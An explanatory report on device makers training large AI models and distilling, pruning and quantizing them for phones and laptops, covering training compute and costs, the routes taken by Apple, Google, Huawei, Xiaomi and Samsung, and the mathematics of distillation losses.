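# Should Device Makers Train Their Own Large AI Models and Distil Them for Phones and Laptops?

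## What the strategy is and what the alternatives are

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's phone or laptop instead of in a data centre. Many new phones and laptops come with one, for jobs such as summarising text, taking dictation, editing photos and spotting scam calls. Device makers, which sell this hardware and control at least part of its software, get these models in several ways. The most ambitious is to train a very large model in a data centre, use it to train a much smaller one, shrink the small one further and ship it with the device. Other device makers use another company's large model or do without one.

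### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for each new token until the reply is complete.

Most of that calculation is multiplication and addition, and the numbers the computer multiplies by are the model's parameters, or weights. They start out random, and training sets them. The training software feeds the model a passage of text and checks what probability the model gave to the token that comes next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the right token had a one-in-two chance and 4.6 if it had one in a hundred. The average error over many tokens is called the cross-entropy.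 The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually add a second stage, post-training, which uses example answers and rewards to turn a program that continues text into one that follows instructions.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, has models at both ends of the size range. Its server model MiMo-V2.5 Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, and Xiaomi trained it on 27 trillion tokens, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. Its phone model, MiMo 3B, has about 3 billion parameters, some 340 times fewer. The main reason is memory. A model takes up

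memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

so at 16 bits each the server model needs about 2,000 GB and the phone model 6 GB. An expensive phone has perhaps 12 or 16 GB of working memory, which the operating system and every open app share. Speed and battery life impose limits of their own, because the chip has to fetch weights from memory for each token it writes. Phi Silica, Microsoft's small model for Windows laptops, had 3.3 billion parameters at its launch in 2024 and drew 1.5 watts, as Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica* reported. A single data-centre chip can draw several hundred.

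A mixture-of-experts design loosens the memory limit somewhat. It divides much of the model into parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. MiMo-V2.5 Pro, for example, has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Huawei's Kirin 9050 phone chip runs a 30-billion-parameter model with about 2 billion active, according to TechNode's *Huawei details how Kirin 9050 runs a 30-billion-parameter model on device* (2026). 凤凰网's *华为麒麟9050系列官宣搭载新一代达芬奇架构NPU* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that this takes under 2.5 GB of extra memory. Thirty billion weights would fill 7.5 GB even at 2 bits each, so most of the model must sit outside working memory at any moment. Samsung announced in late 2025 that its research division could run a 30-billion-parameter model, which normally takes over 16 GB, in less than 3 GB. The total parameter count of phone models has therefore risen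 as much as tenfold, but each token still uses only a few billion.

### From the large model to the phone

The full strategy has six steps. The company first trains a large model. It then distils that model by training a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of the large one, the teacher. The student may copy the text the teacher writes, or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information. The company then prunes the student, removing weights, neurons or whole layers that contribute little, and quantizes it, storing each remaining weight in fewer bits. Finally, it ships the result inside the operating system and keeps larger models on servers for requests that the small one handles badly. Engineers often change the order, for instance by pruning first and then distilling to restore the lost quality.

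Quantization shows how much the later steps matter. Xiaomi's chip and model teams together developed a scheme that limits each weight to one of five values, which reduced MiMo 3B to an average of 2.6 bits per weight, according to a report from the company's briefing (梁, 2026, *三颗芯片发布后，小米为什么仍没定义AI手机？*). By the formula above, this shrinks the model from 6 GB to a little under 1 GB.

Apple has published the fullest account of a finished product line. Its third generation of Apple Foundation Models, presented in June 2026, has two models that run on the device and three that run on servers. The on-device models are AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Apple writes that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them. It also used quantization-aware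 training, which simulates lower-precision numbers during training so that the weights can adjust to them. Apple sends its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and multi-step use of software tools, to the largest server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

That last step takes the user's data off the phone, which weakens one of the main selling points of on-device AI. Apple addresses this with Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed to keep even Apple from seeing the data. *Samsung is working on a private cloud for Galaxy AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains how it works. An outside company relays each request to hide the phone's internet address, and one-time passes prove that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. The phone also checks the server's software against a public record and sends the request only if they match. Google has built a comparable system, and Siddiqui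 found code for one in a test version of Samsung's phone software, though Samsung hasn't announced it. For now, Samsung promises users of its cloud features that it won't store their images, and lets them turn those features off.

### What "own ecosystem" can mean

People who favour the full strategy often say that a device maker should build on its "own ecosystem". The phrase covers at least five assets (chips, data centres, data, software and devices), and hardly any company has all of them. The processors that train a large model also have little in common with the one inside a phone, so the two kinds of chip need to be considered separately.

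Huawei comes closest to the complete set. It designs the Kirin chips in its phones, runs a cloud business and has its own operating system, HarmonyOS. The head of its cloud division, Zhang Ping'an, said in 2025 that Huawei trains its Pangu models only on its own Ascend hardware and software, while the other leading models had used American chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Huawei Cloud upgrades LLMs with Pangu Models 5.5*.

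Apple designs its own phone and laptop chips, and most of its server models run on Apple silicon too. But it trained the current generation of models on cloud TPUs, chips that Google designs, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres. Microsoft has the data centres and the operating system, but other firms make most Windows laptops. It trained Mu, the small model behind the Windows settings assistant, on NVIDIA chips in its own cloud, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Mu Brings Natural Language Chats to Windows 11’s Settings Menu*.

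The many phones Samsung sells run Google's Android underneath Samsung's own interface, which gives Google a channel to devices it didn't make. Google (2026) reports that its small model, Gemini Nano, is available on more than 140 million devices.

Of a device maker's assets, data is the easiest for outsiders to overrate. A phone maker has access, in principle, to a large record of how people write and speak, but Apple says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. It lists its sources as public, licensed, purchased, open-source and synthetic data, and material from dedicated studies. A company that doesn't make phones could also obtain most of these.

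Owning a layer also doesn't guarantee a better product. Xiaomi did benefit from having its own chip and model teams work together on quantization; the company reported 45% better performance in generating text and 26% lower power use. But 梁 asks whether anything about Xiaomi's "AI phone" would change if a Qualcomm chip of the same generation replaced Xiaomi's own, and finds no feature at the briefing that depended on the in-house chip. Speed and battery life are useful, but they are a smaller advantage than the word "ecosystem" implies.

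### Four routes to a small model

A device maker that wants a small model of its own can take one of four routes.

1. It can train its own teacher. The company pays for the large model and controls everything about it, including the data, the design and full access to the token probabilities. It can also put the large model to work on its servers.
2. It can license another company's large model as the teacher. The device maker ends up with its own student, but the contract decides how much of the teacher's output it may see, what it may do with it and for how long.
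3. It can start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and then adapt and shrink it. Licences differ. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and further training without asking permission.
4. It can train the small model directly on text, with no teacher, so that all the computing goes into the model that ships.

These routes overlap. A company on the fourth route that trains on synthetic text from a larger model is distilling, whatever it calls the process. An open-weight model may also have been distilled from a larger one. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) describes E2B and E4B, the two phone-sized versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, as distilled. A device maker that starts from one of them gets some of the benefit of a large teacher model without training or licensing one.

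A company can also use a finished small model from a supplier instead of building its own. Samsung does this for at least one feature, scam detection in the Galaxy S26's phone app, which uses Google's on-device Gemini model, according to Google's *A more intelligent Android on Samsung Galaxy S26*.

### Which route each company uses

Google, which trains its large Gemini models itself, is the clearest example of the first route. Chou and Chang (2026) describe Gemma 4 as the foundation of the next Gemini Nano, which they expected on devices later in 2026 (*Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). The previous version runs on Google's Pixel 10 and the Galaxy S26 (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026).

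Apple has taken the second route. Its overview describes the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and does not mention distillation. But *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an analysis of the release, identifies the teachers as unspecified Gemini models and quotes Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, calling the new models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". By this account, Apple's server models are also students.

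Samsung is harder to classify. Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) reports that hidden menus in Samsung's test software list the company's own model, Gauss 4 E2B, alongside Google's. Google also uses the label "E2B" for the smaller phone-sized Gemma 4, so Samsung might have started from Google's open weights or only copied the naming. Siddiqui found that the private-cloud code refers to Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which suggests open weights on the server side.

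Huawei and Xiaomi both train large models, but the public descriptions don't establish that their phone models were distilled from the large ones. Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro has 505 billion parameters, and Digitimes names quantization and pruning as the techniques behind the 30-billion-parameter phone model but doesn't mention a teacher. If Huawei pruned that model from a larger Pangu, it would still belong close to the first route. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported that Xiaomi released a newer pair of large models in September, but how Xiaomi trained MiMo 3B remains unclear. Microsoft's documentation for Windows 11 version 26H1 is similarly brief, calling Phi Silica "Microsoft-developed" and describing what it does.

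| Company | Route | On-device model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | AFM 3 Core and Core Advanced, with Gemini models as teachers | *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* |
| Google | 1 | Gemini Nano; the next version builds on Gemma 4 | Chou and Chang |
| Samsung | Finished model from Google; route of its own Gauss unclear | Gemini Nano; Gauss 4 E2B in testing | 9to5Google; Gizchina |
| Huawei | Probably 1, possibly 4 | 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts | Digitimes |
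| Xiaomi | 1 or 4 | MiMo 3B | 梁 |
| Microsoft | 1 or 4 | Phi Silica | Microsoft |

Google is the only well-documented example of a device maker using its own large model to train the small one it ships, and it was a leading AI developer before it sold many phones.

### How to judge the strategy

Whether other device makers should follow depends partly on quality per unit of computing. Training a teacher takes a lot of computing, so the fair comparison is with a small model trained using the same total amount. If the company needs the large model for its servers anyway, using it as a teacher adds almost no computing. Results from finished products can't isolate the benefit of distillation. Apple's graders preferred the new AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor, also with 3 billion parameters, on 23.3%. But Apple had also scaled up its pre-training and expanded its post-training,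 so outsiders can't tell how much the teacher contributed.

A company pays for training up front and for server requests one at a time, while a model that runs on the phone shifts the cost of memory and electricity to the buyer. A company that licenses a model also depends on the licensor, which can raise its price or end the deal. Training its own teacher avoids that, although the company may still rent the chips it trains on. Dependence on a licensor also raises a public concern about market power. Google supplies Samsung's finished model, Apple's teacher and the open weights that anyone else might start from. A device maker that trains its own teacher could weaken Google's position, or could just gain more power over its own customers.

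The remaining tests are safety and accountability. A large model's developer works hard to make it refuse dangerous requests and answer truthfully, but a student that matches the teacher on ordinary questions may not have learned the refusals. Pruning and quantization can then change its behaviour again. Once the model is on millions of phones, correcting a fault means updating every one. If one company trained the teacher and another trained the student, someone also has to determine which is responsible for any harm the model causes.

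## Training the large model: whose chips, how many and at what cost

A device maker has to train a large model before it can distil it, and training is usually the most expensive step. Companies train large models on thousands of data-centre chips working together for weeks or months. Phone and laptop chips are instead designed to run a finished model for one person on little power.

### Why training needs thousands of linked chips

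Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. Predicting each token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, these figures apply only to the parameters active for each token.

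Apple has disclosed enough to apply the formula to one of its own models. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a technical report, the company describes training a dense on-device model of about 3 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens, so

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

A fast workstation sustaining 20 trillion useful operations per second would need about 400 years to train Apple's small model. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion training tokens, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take the same workstation about 17,000 years.

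A phone running a model fetches the weights from memory again for every token it generates, while training processes far more text at once. Apple trained its 2024 server model on 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens at each step, almost 17 million tokens in all, so each weight fetched was used in many calculations. Huawei's Pangu team found in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that arithmetic usually limits training, while memory access limits running the model. A phone chip with modest arithmetic power can therefore run a model well but be far too slow to train one.

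Training also needs much more memory per parameter. To run a model, a device stores the weights and some working data. To train it, the chips must also store a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the needed change, and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that smooth those changes from step to step. Apple's first technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* from 2024, describes an optimizer with two such averages per parameter. Apple kept these and the weights at 32 bits, or 4 bytes each, and made a 16-bit copy of the weights for the calculations. Adding the gradient brings the total to roughly

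training memory ≈ 16 bytes × parameters.

By this count, a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 48 GB to train, compared with 0.75 GB for the finished model at 2 bits per weight. Pangu Ultra needs about 2,160 GB. Huawei's training chips have 64 GB each, so holding that much would take 34 of them, with no room left for the intermediate results that the gradient calculation uses.

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei divided the training of its model among 8,192 of its own Ascend chips, eight to a server. Huawei split the calculations within each layer among the eight chips of one server, and split the 94 layers among eight servers, so one copy of the model occupied 64 chips. The cluster held 128 copies, which processed different text and then pooled their gradients.

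The link speed needed between chips depends on which part of the work crosses the link. Chips that share a layer exchange results constantly, so Huawei kept them inside one server, where every chip has a direct connection to every other. Between servers, each link carried 200 gigabits per second. Apple arranged its 2024 run similarly, in eight groups of 1,024 chips. Chips in different groups communicated only to pool gradients, because the links inside a group were orders of magnitude faster.

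Chips also lose time waiting for each other. When layers sit on different servers, the last server has nothing to do until the first results reach it. With *p* stages and *n* small batches of text, the idle share is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n).

With eight pipeline stages and 16 batches, the chips are idle about 30% of the time. Huawei cut this to 6.8% by giving each chip six smaller, separate pieces of the model instead of one large piece, so work reached the later chips sooner.

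Training efficiency is usually measured by utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. Pangu Ultra reached just over 52%, and Apple's 2024 server model about 52% on Google's chips. High utilisation is harder to reach with mixtures of experts, because the software has to send each token to whichever chips hold the experts it needs. Huawei's 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE reached 30% on about 6,000 chips, after much work to raise it from 18.9%. At 30%, the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, so training on 10 trillion tokens would still take 79 days. Hardware also fails during runs this long. Apple counted 93% of its 2025 server run as good output, even with software that recovers from faults automatically.

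### What company workstations can do

A device maker can use the many powerful computers in its offices for the early work. Apple's MLX, an open-source machine-learning library for its own chips, can run and fine-tune models on a Mac and can split a job across several linked Macs. At 16 bytes per parameter, a workstation with 128 GB of memory could hold the training state of a model with up to 8 billion parameters, though intermediate results also take up memory and lower that limit. The workstation can handle a larger model by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged.

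One workstation running at 20 trillion operations per second could, in a month, train a 100-million-parameter model on about 86 billion tokens or fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model on about 3 billion. That is enough to test a data filter, compare two designs or adapt a model to a particular feature. A single server can do more. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) used one with eight Ascend chips to train a 7-billion-parameter Huawei model, introduced in *Pangu Embedded* (2025), to reason more briefly while keeping about the same accuracy on school-level maths problems.

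Large developers depend on small experiments too. Apple tried different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, on a much narrower model before choosing one for its 2024 models. Huawei's Pangu Ultra team used a 2.6-billion-parameter model to test its data ratings, and found that training on low-rated text took 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same performance. For its later mixture-of-experts model, Huawei simulated around 10,000 possible designs. It checked the simulator against a real 4.2-billion-parameter model on 128 chips, which took 3.40 seconds per training step compared with the predicted 3.03.

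But even these "small" experiments can be too large for an office workstation. To test a method for stabilising training, Huawei trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. That required about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the workstation above 37 years. Some problems also appear only at full size. The Pangu team found that its 718-billion-parameter model behaved differently in training from smaller ones of the same type.

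A company that wants a large teacher has to buy or rent a proper cluster, because even a thousand linked Macs would be too slow. With no time lost to communication, they would need almost five months for Apple's 3-billion-parameter run and 17 years for Pangu Ultra. Communication would add to those times, since a Thunderbolt 5 cable carries 80 gigabits per second, less than half the speed of Huawei's links between servers.

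### Who trained on what

Apple has trained all three generations of its foundation models on Google's TPUs. The 2024 server model used 8,192 TPU v4 chips and 6.3 trillion tokens in its main training phase, and that year's on-device model used 2,048 of the newer v5p chips. The 2025 server model used 8,192 v5p chips and 13.4 trillion tokens. Apple gives no numbers for the 2026 family and says only that it "significantly scaled" this phase on the latest TPUs.

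Apple owned the training recipe and the devices, but not the training chips. It also wrote the training software, AXLearn, which builds on Google's JAX library and is meant for public clouds in general. That should make it easier to change supplier, although moving a run this large to another kind of chip would still take a lot of engineering. Apple's own server chips have run its server models since 2024, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's new Foundation Models explained*, but running a model is easier than training one.

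Huawei is the strongest evidence that a device maker can train large models without American processors. Besides the two Pangu Ultra models, it pre-trained openPangu 2.0 Pro entirely on its Ascend 910B chips, using about 34 trillion tokens, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026).

Huawei is less independent than this suggests, though. Open Source For You adds that earlier Ascend chips reportedly contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory made by Samsung, and that future ones will probably rely on the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and CXMT. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei to remain behind NVIDIA in performance, and doubts that more Chinese memory production will close the gap in the number of chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that training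 remains the weak point for Chinese chipmakers in general. The advance it covers was in post-training, usually the smaller stage of training. A Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust all the weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the Shenzhen government's account in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026).

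Owning chips also doesn't guarantee that they are available for training. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's device business, said in June 2026 that much of the company's computing power serves other Chinese firms, leaving "very limited resources for ourselves", as quoted in China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026). He gave this as a reason for choosing a model with several hundred billion parameters instead of a larger one. Ascend chips are scarce, so using them for Pangu means giving up rental income. According to Huawei's deployment guide, 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), even running the company's 718-billion-parameter model takes at least 32 chips with 64 GB each.

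Google has the phone, the training chip and a leading model, and it rents the same type of chip to Apple. The other device makers have some of these. Microsoft has the data centres but used NVIDIA chips for Mu. Samsung makes memory for AI chips and has published little about how it trains Gauss. Xiaomi designs chips for phones, AI acceleration and self-driving. *小米AI研发占比超30%，MiMo大模型能追上一线水平吗？* (咖啡与年报, 2026), an investment column, describes these chips as a dedicated computing base for Xiaomi's MiMo models, but its examples are a phone, a tablet and a prototype box that runs a 120-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model side by side. The chips help Xiaomi run models, but it still needs a training cluster.

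### What a training run costs

Developers rarely publish the full cost of a training run, but the compute formula gives a rough estimate. A TPU v5p performs at most 459 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At half that rate, training Apple's 3-billion-parameter model would take about 305,000 chip-hours, or six days on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $1 million.

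The table applies the same assumptions to larger models. Xiaomi and Huawei used other hardware, so these figures show what the runs would cost at one common price, not what the companies paid. The sizes of the two Xiaomi models come from *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and the model card for *MiMo V2.5 Pro*.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated rent |
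|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device, 2025 | 3 billion | 14 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | $0.6–1.2 million |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $6–12 million |
| openPangu 2.0 Pro | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $9–18 million |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 billion | 27 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | $16–33 million |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $26–52 million |
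| Hypothetical frontier run | – | – | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $240 million to $4.8 billion |

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The rent would be two-thirds higher at the 30% utilisation Huawei reached with its mixture-of-experts model. Xiaomi did part of its arithmetic at 8 bits, which some chips handle about twice as fast. The last row is the least certain, because the developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their training compute, and newer chips do more work per dollar. A frontier training run today probably costs between $100 million and a few billion dollars.

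The models in the middle rows were much cheaper to train. Pangu Ultra, a dense model, used more compute than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has over seven times as many total parameters. A device maker can get a capable teacher in this price range without matching the largest runs in the world. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5-Pro's successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, was the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in September 2026, and that it scored above xAI's closed Grok 4.6.

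Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts, adds to the cost of pre-training. Xiaomi spent about $2.62 million on it for the Pro model and $850,000 for the smaller Flash. Each of 30 training steps used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, and the whole run took less than six days. The Pro run covered roughly 100 billion tokens, under 0.5% of the number used to pre-train its predecessor, but cost perhaps a tenth as much as that pre-training. It cost more per token because the model has to write its own attempts before it can learn from them. Producing the attempts took 43.8% of the money, grading them 12.7% and updating the model 43.5%. Xiaomi showed the costs on a public web page during the runs. Together the two models were costing more than $30,000 an hour in mid-September, according to 中国宁波网's *每小时成本超3万美元！沉寂半年后小米罗福莉直播大模型训练过程*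 (2026).

Even so, these runs are a small part of Xiaomi's AI budget. The company planned to spend 16 billion yuan (over $2 billion) on AI in 2026, 咖啡与年报 reports. That covers chips and robots as well as models, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to MiMo, but the total is many times the estimated rent for one large run. A company also pays for failed experiments, data and salaries, and it has to keep training new models, since a teacher that was good in 2025 is mediocre now. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, has announced 200 billion yuan of research and development across the whole company over five years, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi plans RMB 200 billion in R&D spending* (2026).

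### Capital spending

The large cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) together spent about $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *Apple's AI Bet* (Dubach, 2025), and their spending has risen sharply since. Apple's total capital spending in its 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, including factory tooling, shops and offices.

This comparison understates Apple's commitment. Google's cost of building a data centre counts as capital spending, but the rent Apple pays for chips in that data centre is an operating expense. The cloud companies also build for millions of customers, and much of their hardware runs models instead of training them. A device maker that needs a cluster for only a few months a year has good reason to rent.

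Apple could afford to do more. Dubach puts its cash and securities at $157 billion, enough to pay for dozens of runs even at the top of the estimate above. He interprets Apple's restraint as a bet that large models will become interchangeable and that the profit will go to whoever has the customers, though he admits that a sudden jump in capability could prove the bet wrong. Many smaller device makers could afford a $30 million run, but few could pay for a frontier run every year.

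### Keeping the people who know how

Training a large model also takes skilled researchers, and Apple has lost important ones. Ruoming Pang, who led its foundation models team, left for Meta in July 2025. John Giannandrea, the head of AI, announced his retirement that December, after responsibility for Siri had already passed to Mike Rockwell. Apple then hired Amar Subramanya, who had spent 16 years at Google, to lead its AI work. Apple may still be able to train a frontier model, but departures like these make it harder to build on what the last team learned.

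Chinese device makers have both hired and lost leaders of their AI teams. Lei hired Luo Fuli, who leads the MiMo team, from DeepSeek. At Huawei, Yu took charge of large models again in the autumn of 2025, and the head of the Pangu team left the following spring, according to a headline listed with DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026).

A team that uses a cluster well can be worth thousands of extra chips, judging by Huawei's figures. Raising utilisation from 18.9% to 30% let Huawei's 6,000 chips do the work of about 9,500, assuming the old efficiency would have held in a cluster of that size. The extra 3,500 chips would have been expensive, and Huawei might not have been able to get them. A device maker can rent a cluster much faster than it can assemble such a team. It needs some of the same expertise even if it licenses the teacher model,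 because it still has to train the student model.

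## How a small model is trained to imitate a large one

In ordinary training, a language model learns from the one token that comes next in the text. A teacher model can supply more information because it calculates a probability for every token that could have come next.

### The distillation loss

For each token in its vocabulary, a language model first calculates a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

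probability of token *a* = exp(*z*(*a*) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*(*b*) ÷ τ),

where *z*(*a*) is the logit of token *a* and the sum runs over every token *b* in the vocabulary. The temperature, τ, is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, which gives the less likely tokens more influence on the student.

At each position in the text, the training software calculates

loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln *q*(true token)] + λ × τ² × [−Σ *p*(*a*) ln *q*(*a*)].

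Here *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's. The left-hand part is the usual error on the token that actually came next, at the normal temperature. The right-hand part measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's probabilities, with both models at temperature τ. The mixing weight λ sets how much each part counts. Setting it to 0 leaves the teacher out, and setting it to 1 ignores the true token.

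*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the paper that gave the method its name, recommended a high temperature and a small weight on the true labels. A small model usually can't match its teacher exactly, and the true labels steer its errors towards the right answer. Raising the temperature to τ divides the teacher's effect on the student's weights by about τ², so the factor τ² is there to keep the balance between the teacher and the true labels from changing with the temperature.

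Language models may not need an adjusted temperature or the true tokens. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. A temperature of 1 produced the best students, and training on the teacher's predictions alone (λ = 1) worked about as well as the best mixture of predictions and true tokens.

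### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the next word in the training text is "cup".

| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the true word | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| bowl | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
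| shoe | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Without the teacher, the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. With only the teacher (λ = 1, τ = 1), it is

0.60 × 0.916 + (0.30 + 0.09 + 0.01) × 1.609 = 1.19,

since −ln 0.20 is 1.609 for each of the other three words. A mixture with λ = 0.9 gives 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 1.19 = 1.17.

The two losses have different minimums, so the higher number doesn't mean that the student does worse with a teacher. Ordinary loss falls to zero if the student gives "cup" all the probability, but the loss against the teacher can't fall below 0.93, its value when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The gap, 1.19 − 0.93 = 0.26, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training on the teacher's probabilities amounts to reducing this gap.

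The last two columns give the target probability minus the student's, which sets the direction and strength of the push on each logit. Training on the true word alone lowers "mug" as much as "shoe", while training on the teacher's probabilities raises "mug" and lowers "shoe". The student could eventually learn this from ordinary text, because some sentences about tea mention mugs, but it would need many of them. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06, so the ranking of the unlikely words affects training more.

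Researchers still disagree about why distillation works. Busbridge and colleagues list several explanations, including that the teacher's ranking of wrong answers carries information and that distillation removes noise from the training signal. In the example, the noise is that this writer happened to choose "cup".

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the worked example, the teacher calculates logits, or the probabilities that come from them, at each position in existing text, and the student is trained to match them. For this, a developer needs either the teacher's weights or a service that returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The two models should also share a vocabulary, because otherwise their probabilities don't line up token by token.

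Storing the teacher's probabilities is also a problem. Apple's 2024 phone model had a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, so a full set of probabilities at 16 bits each takes 98 kilobytes for every token of training text. The 6.3 trillion tokens in its main training phase would require about 600,000 terabytes. A developer can avoid storing all this by running the teacher alongside the student, or by keeping only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

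A simpler method is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them, using the ordinary loss. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this technically works even with a closed model behind a paid service, and the two models can have different vocabularies. The weakness is that the student is trained only to continue good text. When it makes a mistake in its own writing, it has to continue from a passage unlike those in its training, and one error can lead to more. Researchers call this exposure bias.

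On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by having the student write. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the way a model chooses its next action, here its next token. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. The loss for a token is

ln *q*(token) − ln *p*(token).

If the student in the example writes "shoe", its loss is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.01) = 3.0, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "cup", the loss is ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.41, and the word becomes more likely. The teacher's probabilities therefore provide feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one reward for the whole answer.

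*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) describes a version of distillation that uses only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student wrote, so the developer doesn't need the teacher's full list of probabilities. A service that returns only text still isn't enough, because the teacher has to score the student's answer.

The average of this loss over the student's own choices is also a KL divergence, but with the two models' roles reversed. In the example it is 0.52, nearly all from "shoe". A student that always wrote "cup" would score 0.51, even though it would never use "mug", which is also a good word. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as mode-seeking, meaning that the loss strongly penalises output to which the teacher gives a low probability, but hardly penalises the student for missing some of the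 teacher's good alternatives. That may suit a phone model, which can't reproduce everything a large model does, but it could also make the student's writing less varied.

A developer with full access can combine these methods, because the source of the text and the kind of feedback are separate choices. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separates them by starting each pair of students from the same checkpoint, comparing their probabilities with the same teacher's, and changing only which model writes the text.

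### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team post-trained six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, in two phases. The smaller models first trained on answers that larger Qwen3 models had written. They then wrote their own answers, and the team trained them to match their logits to those of a teacher model with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

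To test the second phase, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first phase and trained it further on maths and programming in two ways. AIME is a hard American maths contest for school students, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
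| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

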